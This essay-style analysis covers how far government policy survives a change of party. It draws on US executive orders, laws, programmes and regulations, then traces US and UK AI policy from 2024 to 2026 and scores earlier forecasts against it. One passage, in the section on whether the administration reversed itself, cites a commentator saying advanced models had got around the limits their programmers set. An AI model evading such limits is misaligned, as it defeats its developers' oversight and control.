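Appointments are another useful sign, although they come after the election. Menem's choice of a minister from Bunge y Born was a better guide to his economic policy than anything he had said in the campaign. Close races are a weaker sign. Fear of losing gives candidates a reason to hide their plans, but many still mean what they say.

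The time left before the next election also helps explain when leaders depart from what they said. In a model by Brandice Canes-Wrone, Michael Herron and Kenneth Shotts, as summarised by Stanford Graduate School of Business, newly elected leaders can choose an unpopular policy they think is right because voters have time to see it work. Near an election, they have more reason to do what is popular. Fujimori switched after ten days and the younger Bush after 52. The elder Bush waited 17 months, but still had more than two years before he faced the voters.

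Whether a politician means a promise is the hardest thing to judge in advance. Menem's and Cameron's promises looked equally firm during their campaigns, and only later interviews suggested that one of them had been pretending. Even insiders can misjudge their own side. In early March 2001, less than two weeks before Bush's letter to the senators, Whitman assured other countries' environment ministers in Italy that the president would keep his promise on carbon dioxide.

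## How much of the old government's policy survives a change of party?

Earlier governments made nearly all the policy in force on a new government's first day. Forecasters therefore need a base rate for continuity, meaning the share of policies that normally outlast a change of party. This rate depends mostly on a policy's legal form. A US president can revoke an executive order within a day, but Congress may need years to repeal a law and often never does.

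### Executive orders up to 2021

In *To Revoke or Not Revoke?* (2017), the political scientist Sharece Thrower studied why some executive orders last longer than others. She applied survival analysis, which medical researchers use to estimate how long patients live after treatment, to orders from 1937 to 2013. In her theory, how long an order lasts depends on both the conditions in which a president signed it and those that later presidents face. Orders that presidents signed while in conflict with Congress lasted longer. In *Executive Order Formation and the Duration of Policy*, Thrower attributes this to their higher quality and the wider agreement behind them.

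*Executive action that lasts* (Lowande and Poznansky 2024) corrected some errors in an earlier dataset of US executive orders and extended it to January 2021, for a total of nearly 6,500 orders. Presidents never revoked 74 percent of the orders that weren't ceremonial (such as those closing offices for a holiday). An order had an 11 percent chance of being revoked in the next full presidential term. That chance was about 4.5 percentage points higher if the next president came from the other party, and about 3 points higher if the signing president's party controlled Congress. These figures suggest that a successor from the other party would revoke about 15 of every 100 orders in one term.

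Much of this revoking is housekeeping. Presidents from the same party as the order's signer did more than half of it, and in 29 percent of cases presidents revoked their own orders. In 1986 Ronald Reagan revoked over 360 orders at once, about 23 percent of all the revocations in Thrower's data, which the White House described as obsolete or inactive. James Pfiffner and Josh Lee of George Mason University also found that the yearly number of reversals differed little after a change of party, according to the Schar School's *A Study of Presidential Power* (2017).

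The political explanations are also fragile. In their supplement, Lowande and Poznansky reran Thrower's models with different control variables and could make each main effect positive, negative or indistinguishable from zero. The result that held up best was the least surprising, that presidents revoke more of the orders issued by predecessors they disagree with.

Presidents can also change an order without revoking it. *Between Two Fires*, a later manuscript by Thrower, reports that presidents altered half of the orders issued between 1949 and 2013 in some way. They revoked 31 percent, amended 21 percent and superseded 9 percent, and some orders fall into more than one group. Amendments were mostly small, and fewer than 1 percent of them essentially rewrote the order. Presidents altered fewer orders when they faced a hostile or united Congress or high public disapproval.

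Some executive orders have effects that a later president cannot undo by revoking them. Since 1997 the federal government has given local police surplus military property worth more than $7.4 billion. Barack Obama restricted the transfers by executive order in 2015, but police forces already had armoured vehicles and rifles. Donald Trump lifted the restrictions in 2017. Lowande and Poznansky classed 41 percent of all orders as having such effects because the orders released, moved or assigned government property or staff. Presidents revoked 21 percent of these orders and 30 percent of the others.

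Orders of this kind were the majority until the early 1950s but have made up only about one in five since Reagan. Modern presidents mostly use orders to start policy processes or change the rules for agencies, and a successor can easily reverse such orders. The long-run rates therefore probably understate how vulnerable a recent president's orders are to reversal.

### The mass revocations of 2021 and 2025

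In roughly their first 100 days, George W. Bush revoked 5 earlier executive orders, Obama 9, Trump 13 and Joe Biden 67, according to *Biden in Action* (Woolley and Peters, 2021). Counts this early can miss many revocations. Bush, for example, had revoked 25 of Bill Clinton's orders by the end of his first year.

Trump then broke Biden's record on his first day back in office, January 20, 2025. His order *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (Federal Register, 2025) revoked 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda, including the one on artificial intelligence. In March he rescinded 19 more, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025). By April 16 he had revoked 111 earlier presidential orders of all kinds, all but five of them from Biden's term, according to the American Presidency Project's *Donald Trump-II* (2025). One of the five was Lyndon Johnson's 1965 order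 against discrimination by federal contractors, which ten presidents, including Trump in his first term, had left in force.

After a year back in office, Trump had revoked 104 of Biden's 162 executive orders, according to The Washington Times (2026). That is 64 percent, though the newspaper gives it as 62. The remaining 58 were not all minor. MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, reported that Biden's two main cybersecurity orders had survived the first wave of revocations, and in June 2025 Trump amended one of them instead of revoking it.

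The long-run rate of about 15 percent implied that Trump would revoke some 24 of Biden's orders over a whole term, but he revoked more than four times as many in one year. Biden's first months were a better guide, since his 67 revocations equaled about 30 percent of the 220 orders Trump had signed in his first term. Two cases are too few for a reliable base rate, though, and both presidents began with Congress on their side. If Thrower's manuscript is right, a president facing a hostile Congress would revoke somewhat fewer.

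For some policies, the forecaster can ignore the general rate. The "Mexico City" policy, which Reagan introduced, bars American aid to foreign organisations that provide abortions. At all six changes of party from 1993 to January 2025, the new president reversed his predecessor's position on it soon after taking office.

Revoking an order also does not by itself restore what existed before it. The American Presidency Project suspects that programmes take longer to rebuild than to demolish, and that Trump generally aimed to demolish them. A successor could revoke his orders on the first day and still spend years replacing the staff who had left.

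### Laws

Congress repeals major laws fairly regularly, but more often in some periods than in others. Ragusa and Birkhead (2015) compiled major repeals from 1877 to 2012 and found that repeals rise sharply when the majority party is united and has just returned from a long time in the minority. An example is the Republican majority elected in 1994, which won the House for the first time in 40 years. In their statistical model, repeal becomes more likely as voters replace the coalition that passed the law, and less likely as the House and Senate move further apart, according to LegBranch's *When Does Congress Repeal Legislation?* (2015).

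This suggests caution in predicting repeal after the next change of government. Parties in Congress are more united than they used to be, which should make repeal easier, but neither party has recently been out of power for close to 40 years.

Even a united party can fail to repeal the old government's policy. Ragusa and Birkhead's *Congress in Reverse* recounts how Republicans held more than fifty symbolic votes against the Affordable Care Act over six years, yet failed to repeal most of it when they controlled Congress and the presidency in 2017. The last serious attempt that summer failed in the Senate, 51 to 49, with three Republicans voting against it.

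However, Congress or the courts later repealed or weakened several of the law's most consequential provisions (Scheffler 2024). In 2017, for instance, Congress cut the penalty for not having health insurance to zero, and in 2019 it repealed a tax on expensive health plans before it took effect. Scheffler attributes such losses partly to a trade-off between getting the law enacted and making it hard to undo. A forecast that the Affordable Care Act would survive would have been correct but would have missed these changes.

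Biden's laws also survived only in part. In July 2025 Republicans ended or shortened many of the clean-energy tax credits in his Inflation Reduction Act. His infrastructure law and the CHIPS and Science Act, which provided $52.7 billion for American semiconductor manufacturing, were still intact a year into Trump's second term.

The way these laws passed may explain the difference. Both intact laws had considerable Republican support in the Senate, while the Inflation Reduction Act had none. Democrats passed it through reconciliation, and Republicans used the same simple-majority procedure to cut it back. A law that one party passes alone is probably much easier for the other party to attack.

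### Federal programmes

A programme can end even if the law that created it is never repealed. A 2010 study by Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell covered all 2,059 federal programmes established between 1971 and 2003 and found high rates of cuts, changes and eliminations, according to the University of Chicago's *Harris School professors study the lifespan of legislation*. Programmes changed more when control of Congress changed parties, and an unusual number ended in Reagan's first year, just after Republicans had won the Senate for the first time in 26 years.

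The political scientist Eric Patashnik told the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, that a programme in its first decade has a 4 to 5 percent chance each year of ending or changing substantially. At that rate, 15 to 19 percent of young programmes would end or change substantially during a four-year presidential term (1 − 0.96⁴ to 1 − 0.95⁴), and 34 to 40 percent would do so over ten years.

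A programme's risk of being ended is highest in its first decade, so the outgoing government's own programmes are more at risk than older ones such as Social Security. People who say that government programmes last for ever are mostly thinking of the old ones, which have already survived their riskiest years.

### Regulations

A regulation is a rule with the force of law that an agency writes under a statute. The agency usually has to publish a proposal, take public comments, respond to the important ones and give reasons for its final decision. Repealing a regulation requires the same steps. The Supreme Court confirmed this in 1983, when it ruled against the Reagan administration for repealing a requirement for airbags or automatic seat belts without adequately explaining why. According to the Center for Public Integrity, a president often can't cancel a regulation personally and can only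 direct the agency to begin the process.

A new Congress can use a simple majority in each chamber and the president's signature to cancel regulations that agencies completed in the previous Congress's last 60 legislative days. Only days when Congress is in session count, so the period usually goes back to the previous summer. The American Presidency Project's table of laws from each president's first 100 days lists 11 that disapproved rules or took similar actions in 2017, none in 2021 and 3 by late April 2025. A forecaster therefore needs to check when an agency completed a regulation as well as what it requires.

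The difficulty in repealing older regulations is winning in court. Bethany Davis Noll, a lawyer who studies regulation, found that agencies lost nearly 80 percent of the challenges to their regulatory policies from Trump's first term. Agencies normally win about 70 percent. Many of the losses came from acting hastily, for example by delaying a rule without asking for comments or giving thin reasons for repealing it. The count includes new policies as well as repeals, so it is only a rough guide to how repeals fare.

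On the last full day of Trump's first term, Davis Noll and Shapiro (2021) argued in *How the Biden Administration Can Undo Trump's Regulatory Policies* that his changes were more vulnerable to reversal than any other recent president's, because he had relied on tools such as executive orders and informal guidance. A year later, Grist (2022) judged Biden's progress on environmental policy mixed, partly because the Trump administration had designed many of its changes to be hard to reverse. These assessments can both be true, since Biden could withdraw guidance quickly but had to go through the full rulemaking process to replace a completed regulation.

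In April 2025, during his second term, Trump told agencies to repeal regulations they considered unlawful without first asking for public comment. Courts had paused or struck down his directives more than 120 times in just over three months, according to The Fulcrum's *Trump's executive orders can make change*. That figure covers directives in general and leaves out the cases he won, so it doesn't show how often repeals of regulations survive in court.

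Trump used the ordinary rulemaking process to change fuel-efficiency standards for cars, which is slow. His administration published a proposal in December 2025, almost 11 months after he took office. The Washington Times describes this as rolling back Biden's standards, but the proposal still had to go through public comment and a final decision before anyone could challenge the result in court.

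### How far does policy move overall?

American states are the best place to measure how much policy as a whole changes when a new party wins, because there are 50 of them and the party in power changes often. *Incremental Democracy* (Caughey, Warshaw and Xu, 2017) scored how liberal each state's policies were in each year from 1936 to 2014. It compared states where a party narrowly won the governorship or legislature with states where the party narrowly lost, and it compared each state with its own earlier record.

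Electing Democrats made state policy more liberal throughout the period, and the effect roughly doubled in recent decades as the parties moved apart. The effect was still small compared with the lasting differences between states. A conservative state would usually still have conservative policies after a Democratic governor left office.

Public opinion partly explains why policy survives a change of party. Caughey and Warshaw, in *Policy Preferences and Policy Change*, used eight decades of data to show that state policy follows the views of the state's residents, but gradually, with small changes adding up to large ones over many years. Only a fraction of this response came through changes in which party held power. Politicians of both parties evidently adjust to their voters, much as House members do when they move to the Senate.

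The results of policy are even harder to change than policy itself. *Noisy Retrospection* (Dynes and Holbein, 2020) examined dozens of state outcomes, including economic growth, crime, school results and health, and found that states performed about equally well under Democrats and Republicans two to four years after an election.

A party can change policy without visibly changing such outcomes. If a state government adopts a policy that will eventually cut crime by 5 percent, with the effect building up evenly over ten years, crime after three years will be 1.5 percent lower than it would otherwise have been. If crime normally rises or falls by several percent a year for other reasons, nobody could detect the effect in one state, and a study of many states might miss it too. Voters at the next election would have no way of knowing that the policy was working.

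Averages can also hide large changes. A government that transforms 5 policies out of 100 hardly moves a general score of state policy, though people who depend on one of those 5 feel the change. Jacob Grumbach, a political scientist interviewed with Holbein in the Niskanen Center's *Do Democrats and Republicans Get Different Results?* (2019), found that party control had recently brought big changes in some policy areas and sometimes affected the outcomes closest to those policies, such as the share of people with health insurance. A state's decision to expand Medicaid directly affects who can enrol, whereas a governor's influence on economic growth is indirect and slow.

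Federal policy may change more than state policy when a new party takes power, because the federal government can borrow freely and controls areas such as immigration and trade. Even so, a forecaster who knows which party will win can be much more confident about whether a particular executive order will survive than about what will happen to crime or economic growth.

### The instruments compared

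The rates in this table come from different periods and measure different things, so they are more reliable for ranking difficulty than for estimating exact odds.

| Instrument | Who can undo it | How quickly | How often it happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order | The president alone | The same day | About 11% in the next term between 1937 and 2021; Trump revoked 64% of Biden's in a year |
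| Agency guidance and enforcement policy | The agency's new leaders | Days to months | No good count, but common after a change of party |
| Regulation from the previous government's last months | Congress by simple majority, with the president's signature | Weeks to months | Up to 11 in the first 100 days of 2017, 3 by late April 2025 |
| Older regulation | The agency, through a new rule-making that courts can review | Often a year or more, plus lawsuits | No overall rate; agencies lost nearly 80% of challenges to their regulatory policies in Trump's first term |
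| Federal programme less than ten years old | Congress, by changing the law or ending the money | Often through the yearly budget | 4 to 5% a year end or change substantially |
| Major law | Congress, usually with 60 votes in the Senate | Months to decades | Seldom as a whole, more often in part |
| Property already sold, built or given away | Often nobody | Slowly, if at all | Presidents revoked 21% of the orders behind such actions, but usually could not reverse the effects |

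## What did platforms and records get right and wrong about AI policy?

Biden's executive order on artificial intelligence lasted less than 15 months. Its repeal was easy to forecast because the 2024 Republican platform promised it. Later policy was much harder to forecast. People who had read the platform and knew Trump's first-term record predicted AI policy well for 2025 but much less accurately for 2026.

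### What a forecaster had in November 2024

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. It gave federal agencies many tasks, from testing AI tools for bias to writing standards for labelling AI-generated content. It also used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over private industry, to make the developers of the most powerful models report their safety test results to the government. Around the same time, his Commerce Department set up the AI Safety Institute to test such models. In August 2024, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and its rival Anthropic agreed to give the institute access to their major new models before and after release.

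The Republicans' July 2024 platform addressed AI in two sentences. In the first, the party promised to "repeal Joe Biden's dangerous Executive Order that hinders AI Innovation", which it said also imposed left-wing ideas on the technology. In the second, it supported "AI Development rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing" instead. Only the first is specific enough to count as a pledge. The Republican National Committee gave no further details of the AI policies it favoured, according to Defense One's *Trump pledges to ax Biden's AI-safety order* (2024).

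Trump had made the same promise at a rally in Iowa in December 2023. He said that on his first day he would cancel the order and also ban the use of AI to censor Americans' speech.

Trump's first-term record on AI was longer than what his platform said about it. In February 2019 he signed an order that told agencies to give AI priority in their research budgets, open more government data and computing power to researchers, and help develop technical standards. It led to a White House memo in November 2020 that warned agencies against regulating AI in ways that needlessly held it back. A second order, in December 2020, set principles for the government's own use of AI, including that it be lawful, accurate and understandable, and told agencies to list their uses of it. Neither order restricted private developers, and Biden left both in force.

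A forecaster who looked only at orders with "artificial intelligence" in the title would have missed Trump's export controls. In January 2020 his Commerce Department began requiring a licence to export one kind of AI software, which analyses satellite images automatically, to almost every country. His administration also restricted sales of American technology to the Chinese company Huawei. The full record showed that Trump disliked regulating business but was quite willing to restrict technology when officials called it a security matter.

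Experts made more detailed forecasts. Adam Thierer, who studies technology policy at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, gave his to The Washington Times (2024) nine days after the election. He fully expected Trump to repeal and replace Biden's order, and thought Trump would restrain federal agencies' regulation of AI. He also predicted an even stronger focus on gaining an advantage over China, a link between AI policy and energy policy, and Republican resistance to "woke AI", meaning systems designed around diversity goals. He said it was unclear how Trump's team viewed open-source AI, what it would do about state AI laws that clashed with federal policy, and whether it would support particular industries.

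The newspaper itself expected Trump to reverse Biden's agenda by putting freedom for AI ahead of safety, though it thought he might keep some of Biden's policies.

In July, Divyansh Kaushik of American Policy Ventures told Defense One that the order mostly gathered information and that many people would agree with it once they looked at the details. His view had some support in polls, where more than 70 percent of both Democrats and Republicans backed many of the order's initiatives, including safety tests for AI systems. An unnamed source at a technology trade association told the publication that repeal would matter little because many of the order's deadlines had already passed. The exception was the continuing requirement to report safety tests.

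These forecasts come from two news articles, so they are not a fair sample of what experts thought. They are useful because they have dates and nobody could revise them later.

### 2025 went mostly as forecast

Trump kept the platform's pledge within hours of taking office on January 20, 2025, when he revoked the AI order along with 77 others. How much the pledge helped forecasters depends on the base rate. If they started from the historical revocation rate of about 15 percent for a successor from the other party, a pledge that made repeal almost certain would have raised its probability to more than 6 times the base rate. Trump revoked 64 percent of Biden's orders within a year, and with that as the base rate, the pledge could have raised the probability to at most 1.6 times the base rate. Nobody knew the 64 percent figure in November 2024, so the pledge was more informative then than it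 seems now.

His rally promise about censorship is harder to score. He signed an order against federal censorship the same day, but it dealt generally with officials' conduct and did not ban any use of AI.

The replacement that Thierer had expected came three days later. According to Klare's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (2026), Executive Order 14179 directed senior officials to end the measures Biden's government had adopted to regulate advanced models. In April the White House budget office replaced Biden's rules on agencies' own use of AI. The new rules kept a chief AI officer in each major agency and extra checks on high-impact uses, roughly as the trade association's source had predicted.

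The administration published its AI Action Plan in July. *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*, a government web page, lists the plan's three pillars as innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. The plan described a race with China for global dominance and called for removing unnecessary regulation. Trump signed several orders the same day, including one that stopped agencies from buying models with built-in ideological bias and another that aimed to speed up permits for data centres and their power supplies. Within nine months of the interview, Thierer's forecasts about replacement, regulation, energy and "woke AI" had all come true.

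His forecast about China was right in tone but too vague to be of much use. A reader might have taken it to mean tighter limits on selling advanced chips to China, but in December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China one of its more powerful AI chips.

All three subjects Thierer had called unclear turned out to be important. The Action Plan encouraged companies to release open models that anyone can download. In August 2025 the government took a stake of about 10 percent in the chipmaker Intel, which few people would have forecast from a Republican platform. The administration also spent much of the year trying to stop states from regulating AI.

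Republicans first tried to preempt state AI laws through Congress, but in July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a budget bill of its ten-year ban on enforcing those laws. On December 11 Trump signed an order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal money from states that kept them. An executive order cannot cancel a state law, so this was still only an attempt at preemption. State legislatures were still passing AI laws in September 2026, mainly on chatbots and automated decisions, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

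The platform did not mention state AI laws, but a forecaster could reasonably have guessed from other evidence that Trump would try to override them. His party often defends the states, but SoRelle and Walker had already found that each party backs federal or state power depending on which helps its policies. By November 2024, Colorado had passed a broad AI law, and California's legislature had passed a strict bill on the largest models, which the governor vetoed. Democrats controlled both states. Trump's first administration had also revoked California's permission to set its own limits on car emissions.

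### The institute that changed its name

The AI Safety Institute outlasted the executive order that accompanied its creation. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left soon after the inauguration, and in June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Action Plan gave the centre the job of testing the most capable models for national security risks, and its staff kept testing them, although removing "safety" from the name had looked like the first step towards closing it.

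In May 2026 CAISI announced new agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI to test some of their models before release. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models the public had never seen (Goldman 2026, *Trump's AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did*). In January Congress had approved up to $10 million to expand the centre, though a conservative think tank judged it underfunded compared with similar institutes abroad.

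The Washington Times was right that some of Biden's policies might survive, although its example was the intelligence agencies' approach to AI, not the institute. The institute probably survived because it tested models only with their developers' agreement. The developers had no reason to lobby against it, and a government that disliked regulation could keep it without regulating anybody.

### The alarm over Mythos

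In April 2026 Anthropic announced a model called Mythos that was unusually good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. The company gave access to a small group of partners so they could repair their systems first. Officials worried about what would happen when criminals or hostile governments had something similar.

Kevin Hassett, the director of the White House's National Economic Council, said on May 6 that the administration was considering an order that would let companies release new models only after they had been proved safe, "just like an FDA drug". The Food and Drug Administration can bar a company from selling a medicine, so the comparison implied that every powerful model would need a licence, a much stronger requirement than any in Biden's order.

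Trump was due to sign an order later that month but cancelled it, saying the order could have hurt American competitiveness. On June 2 he signed a narrower version, Executive Order 14409. According to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order*, much of the narrowing was due to David Sacks, who had left his post as the White House's AI adviser but still had influence. He secured a shorter testing period and a voluntary scheme, although some officials wanted a compulsory one. He and another official also pressed for a clause stating that the order does not authorise any mandatory licence for AI models.

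The order asks companies to let the government examine a new model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The table compares this order with Biden's.

| | Biden's Executive Order 14110 | Trump's Executive Order 14409 |
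|---|---|---|
| Date | October 30, 2023 | June 2, 2026 |
| What it wanted from developers | Reports of safety tests on the most powerful models | Access to new models for up to 30 days |
| Was it compulsory? | Yes, under the Defense Production Act | No |
| Main concerns | Safety, security, discrimination, jobs, AI-generated content | Hacking and the security of computer systems |
| How it chose the models | Mainly by the computing power used in training | By a classified test of hacking ability |
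| Power to stop a release | None | None |

The Congressional Research Service notes that some tasks in the new order resemble those in the one Trump had revoked. This similarity makes Kaushik's remark that people would agree with Biden's order if they read the details more plausible, though he was not predicting what Trump would do.

### From a voluntary review to export controls

The voluntary approach lasted less than two weeks. In mid-June the administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's two newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which forced the company to withdraw them. Later that month officials pressed OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of customers the administration had approved, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026), which summarises reporting by Politico. The government partly eased the controls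 on Mythos 5 but had not explained why it was still blocking Fable 5.

Thierer's November 2024 forecast that Trump would restrain federal agencies held for about a year and a half. He then told Politico that there had been a "vibe shift" in the administration and that the vetting of models was "not voluntary at all". He also said the priority now seemed to be "taking down Anthropic". The quotations appear in *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026), on the website of his think tank, the R Street Institute.

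The administration lifted the controls on June 30 after a Commerce Department review (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*), and customers began to regain access the next day. But the government did not go back to leaving releases to the companies. In mid-July, CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) cited two people who said officials were deciding which companies could use the newest models. A White House official denied that it approved private companies' releases.

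The White House finished its framework for testing models in August but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). In October it was still unclear which models the framework covered.

### The September accord

On September 29 Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, signed a voluntary agreement at the White House. The companies agreed to set up strong internal controls on their models, hire independent auditors to check that the controls worked, and have a committee of each company's board review the auditors' reports. According to Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), the companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised to, and the accord left open the possibility of turning the steps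 into law "over time".

Trump called the accord "morally binding", and nobody announced a way to enforce it. The same day, the vice president also praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*).

The administration did follow up on the accord. On October 4 Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate the government's dealings with the industry (NPR, *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar*, 2026). Within two weeks the group was telling AI companies to report incidents (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026). On December 3 its leaders and the companies agreed to deadlines for four of the accord's main goals. The companies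 are to hire their outside auditors by the end of December, although the accord remains nonbinding (Political Wire, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026).

Few people in November 2024 would have predicted that Trump would appoint an intelligence chief to oversee AI companies. Sacks, his first choice to lead AI policy, was a venture capitalist who opposed most regulation.

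### Scoring the forecasts

Each 2024 forecast in the table has a separate score for each of the two years. The scores are judgements, and the line between "right" and "too vague" is not always clear.

| Forecast or evidence from 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Platform: repeal Biden's AI order | Right | Right, though a new order revived some of its tasks |
| Platform: AI rooted in free speech and human flourishing | Too vague | Too vague |
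| First-term record: promote AI and put few rules on companies | Right | Right about written rules, wrong about releases |
| First-term record: restrict technology on security grounds | Little sign of it for American AI models | Right |
| Thierer: repeal the order and replace it | Right | Right |
| Thierer: restrain agencies' regulation of AI | Right | Wrong from June |
| Thierer: stronger focus on an advantage over China | Right in tone, too vague about chips | Too vague |
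| Thierer: link AI policy to energy policy | Right | Right, since the 2025 plan remained policy |
| Thierer: resist "woke AI" | Right | Right, since the 2025 order remained policy |
| The Washington Times: freedom ahead of safety | Right | Wrong for the most capable models |
| The Washington Times: some of Biden's policies may survive | Right | Right |
| Trade association: repeal would matter little | Mostly right | Too vague to score after so many changes |

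Thierer got four of his five forecasts clearly right in 2025, and three in 2026. The forecast that failed was the most important one to AI companies. Most of his correct forecasts were fairly safe, because Republicans had been complaining about "woke" technology for years and the platform promised more energy. He gave no probabilities, so we can't tell how surprised he should have been by the failure.

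People can also disagree about when a forecast of "restraint" failed. His forecast would have been easier to score if he had said that no federal agency would stop an American company from releasing an AI model before the end of 2026. That version would have held through 2025 and failed in June 2026.

The platform's record depends on which of the three measures one uses. It made one checkable pledge on AI and Trump kept it, so the fulfilment rate is 100 percent. Coverage was poor. The fact sheet that accompanied the June order, White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, lists seven things Trump had done on AI and cybersecurity since he returned to office:

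1. ending Biden's AI policies
2. the Action Plan
3. the order against ideological bias
4. the order on state laws
5. a national cybersecurity strategy
6. a proposed framework for federal AI legislation
7. the June order itself

The platform announced the first item, and its phrase about free speech arguably hinted at the third. On a generous count, then, it covered two of the seven items, or 29 percent. Adding the export controls, the limits on GPT-5.6, the September accord and the Super Intelligence Force lowers that to two of eleven, or 18 percent. These figures are only a rough guide because the White House chose its list for publicity and left out smaller orders. A complete list would almost certainly lower them.

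### Did the administration reverse itself?

Many observers saw 2026 as a reversal. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, called it a "180" in an interview with Goldman. Cameron (2026), in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*, treated even the voluntary June order as a sharp change. Klare described a move to a "more cautious, custodial stance", partly in response to advanced models that had got around the limits their programmers set. In October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) called the result a de facto licensing system.

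Others saw continuity. The Congressional Research Service concluded that the June order broadly continued an approach based on voluntary tests and partnerships with industry. It saw the emphasis move from making AI systems safe to protecting against cyberattacks, but that shift had begun before the order. Duball thought the September accord meant the United States would stick to self-regulation, and reported that Trump still opposed federal legislation. The White House said that, unlike Biden, it was working "hand-in-hand" with industry.

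People who see continuity in Trump's AI policy and people who see a reversal mostly rely on different evidence. The documents support continuity. Trump cancelled the stricter order in May, the June order disclaims any licensing power, and the September accord has no penalties. People who see a reversal point to what officials did between these documents. In June the government made an American company withdraw its best products, which no president had done to an AI developer before. A company would have learned very little from the text of Executive Order 14409 about whether it could release its next model.

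Actions should count for more than documents here, for the same reason that PolitiFact doesn't rate a promise as kept just because the president signed an order about it. Judged by its actions, the administration reversed its hands-off policy towards the most capable models but still opposed permanent rules. By early December 2026 it had not adopted a public licensing rule, and it still preferred agreements with companies to laws. A forecast that Trump would not ask Congress for mandatory safety testing would have been right throughout.

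Trump's controls on AI models went further than Biden's order, so coverage implying that he ended up with Biden's policy is misleading. Biden's order required reports from developers but gave the government no power to block a model. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, told Politico that Trump's actions were far more damaging to AI than anything Biden had attempted and amounted to an almost complete halt to new releases. Khan has an obvious interest in the comparison, and the halt ended days later, when the government lifted its controls on Anthropic's models.

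The reversal does not break the platform's pledge either. The Republicans promised to repeal one order and never said they would not test or restrict models. The change was in the general attitude that readers had inferred from the pledge. Platforms often mislead in this way, because a promise to abolish something is weak evidence of what the party would do if the problem behind it got worse.

Two of the usual causes of drift were present. Mythos was a shock, much as Fukushima was for Merkel, and the administration's factions disagreed about how to respond. Sacks got his way on the text of the June order, but officials who wanted tighter control seem to have got theirs on Anthropic ten days later. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon may also have contributed. In February the company had refused to let the military use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans,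 and the defence secretary had declared it a "supply chain risk".

Using only what was known before the 2024 election, a forecaster could have predicted that Trump would leave AI companies alone unless a model frightened security officials, in which case he would use export controls or similar powers without waiting for Congress. It was reasonable to expect AI systems to get better at hacking, because that was one of the reasons for Biden's order. Polls showed that voters in both parties wanted safety tests, and Trump's first-term record showed how he tended to respond when a technology became a security issue. Nobody could have named the model or the month, and the forecast is easy to write in hindsight.

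### Labour's promise in Britain

In Britain, by contrast, Labour's manifesto for the July 2024 election promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". It also promised to ban the creation of sexually explicit deepfakes, which are realistic fake images of real people.

The research on pledges suggested that Labour would keep this pledge. The party won a majority of more than 170 seats and governed alone, and British governing parties had the best record of keeping pledges among the twelve countries studied. The pledge was specific, it affected only a few companies, and the previous government had already set up an AI Safety Institute with expert staff.

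The first sign that the government might not follow its manifesto on AI came within two weeks of the election. In the King's Speech of July 17, 2024, it said it would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" for the most powerful models, but none of the roughly 40 bills listed with the speech was on AI. The speech was less firm than the manifesto, and Froio and colleagues had found that such speeches predict later laws much better than manifestos do.

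In November 2024 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said that an AI bill would come within the next year. In February 2025 the press reported that ministers had delayed it, partly to stay in step with the Trump administration. The same month the government renamed its AI institute the AI Security Institute, four months before the US government renamed its equivalent. By June, Kyle was planning a wider bill for the next session of parliament that would also deal with copyright. At the end of 2025, almost a year and a half after the election, ministers had still not introduced a bill to regulate the most powerful models.

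A forecast that Labour would pass such a law in its first year would therefore have been wrong. Labour could still keep the pledge, because the next election does not have to be held until August 2029. PolitiFact would probably have rated the pledge "Stalled" at the end of 2025.

The government did better on its deepfake pledge. In June 2025 parliament passed the Data (Use and Access) Act, which made it a crime to create a sexually explicit deepfake of an adult without that person's consent. Both promises were in the same sentence of the manifesto, and the same friendly parliament would have voted on them. But hardly anybody opposed the ban on deepfakes, while binding rules on powerful models would have fallen mainly on American companies that Britain wanted to attract and whose government was hostile to foreign regulation. Schneider and Thomson found that parties in open economies keep fewer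 of their promises to regulate. The promise on powerful models fits that finding, though the size of the government's majority had made it look almost certain to be kept.

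## What can be forecast about AI policy after the next change of government?

A forecaster who relied only on Labour's pledge and its large majority would have left out the American government's hostility to foreign regulation. Forecasters are less likely to forget a kind of evidence if they go through each kind in a fixed order.

### Four steps

Before anything else, the forecaster has to write a question that a stranger could settle on a given date. "The next president will be tougher on AI" can never be clearly wrong. "The next president will revoke the December 2025 order on state AI laws by April 30, 2029" can. Then:

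1. Start from the continuity rate for the policy's legal form. New presidents have lately revoked a third to two-thirds of a rival's executive orders, for example, while a young federal programme has only a 4 to 5 percent chance each year of ending or changing substantially.
2. Adjust for a stated pledge. The adjustment should be large if the promised action is unusual and the winner can take it alone, and small if governments often do such things anyway.
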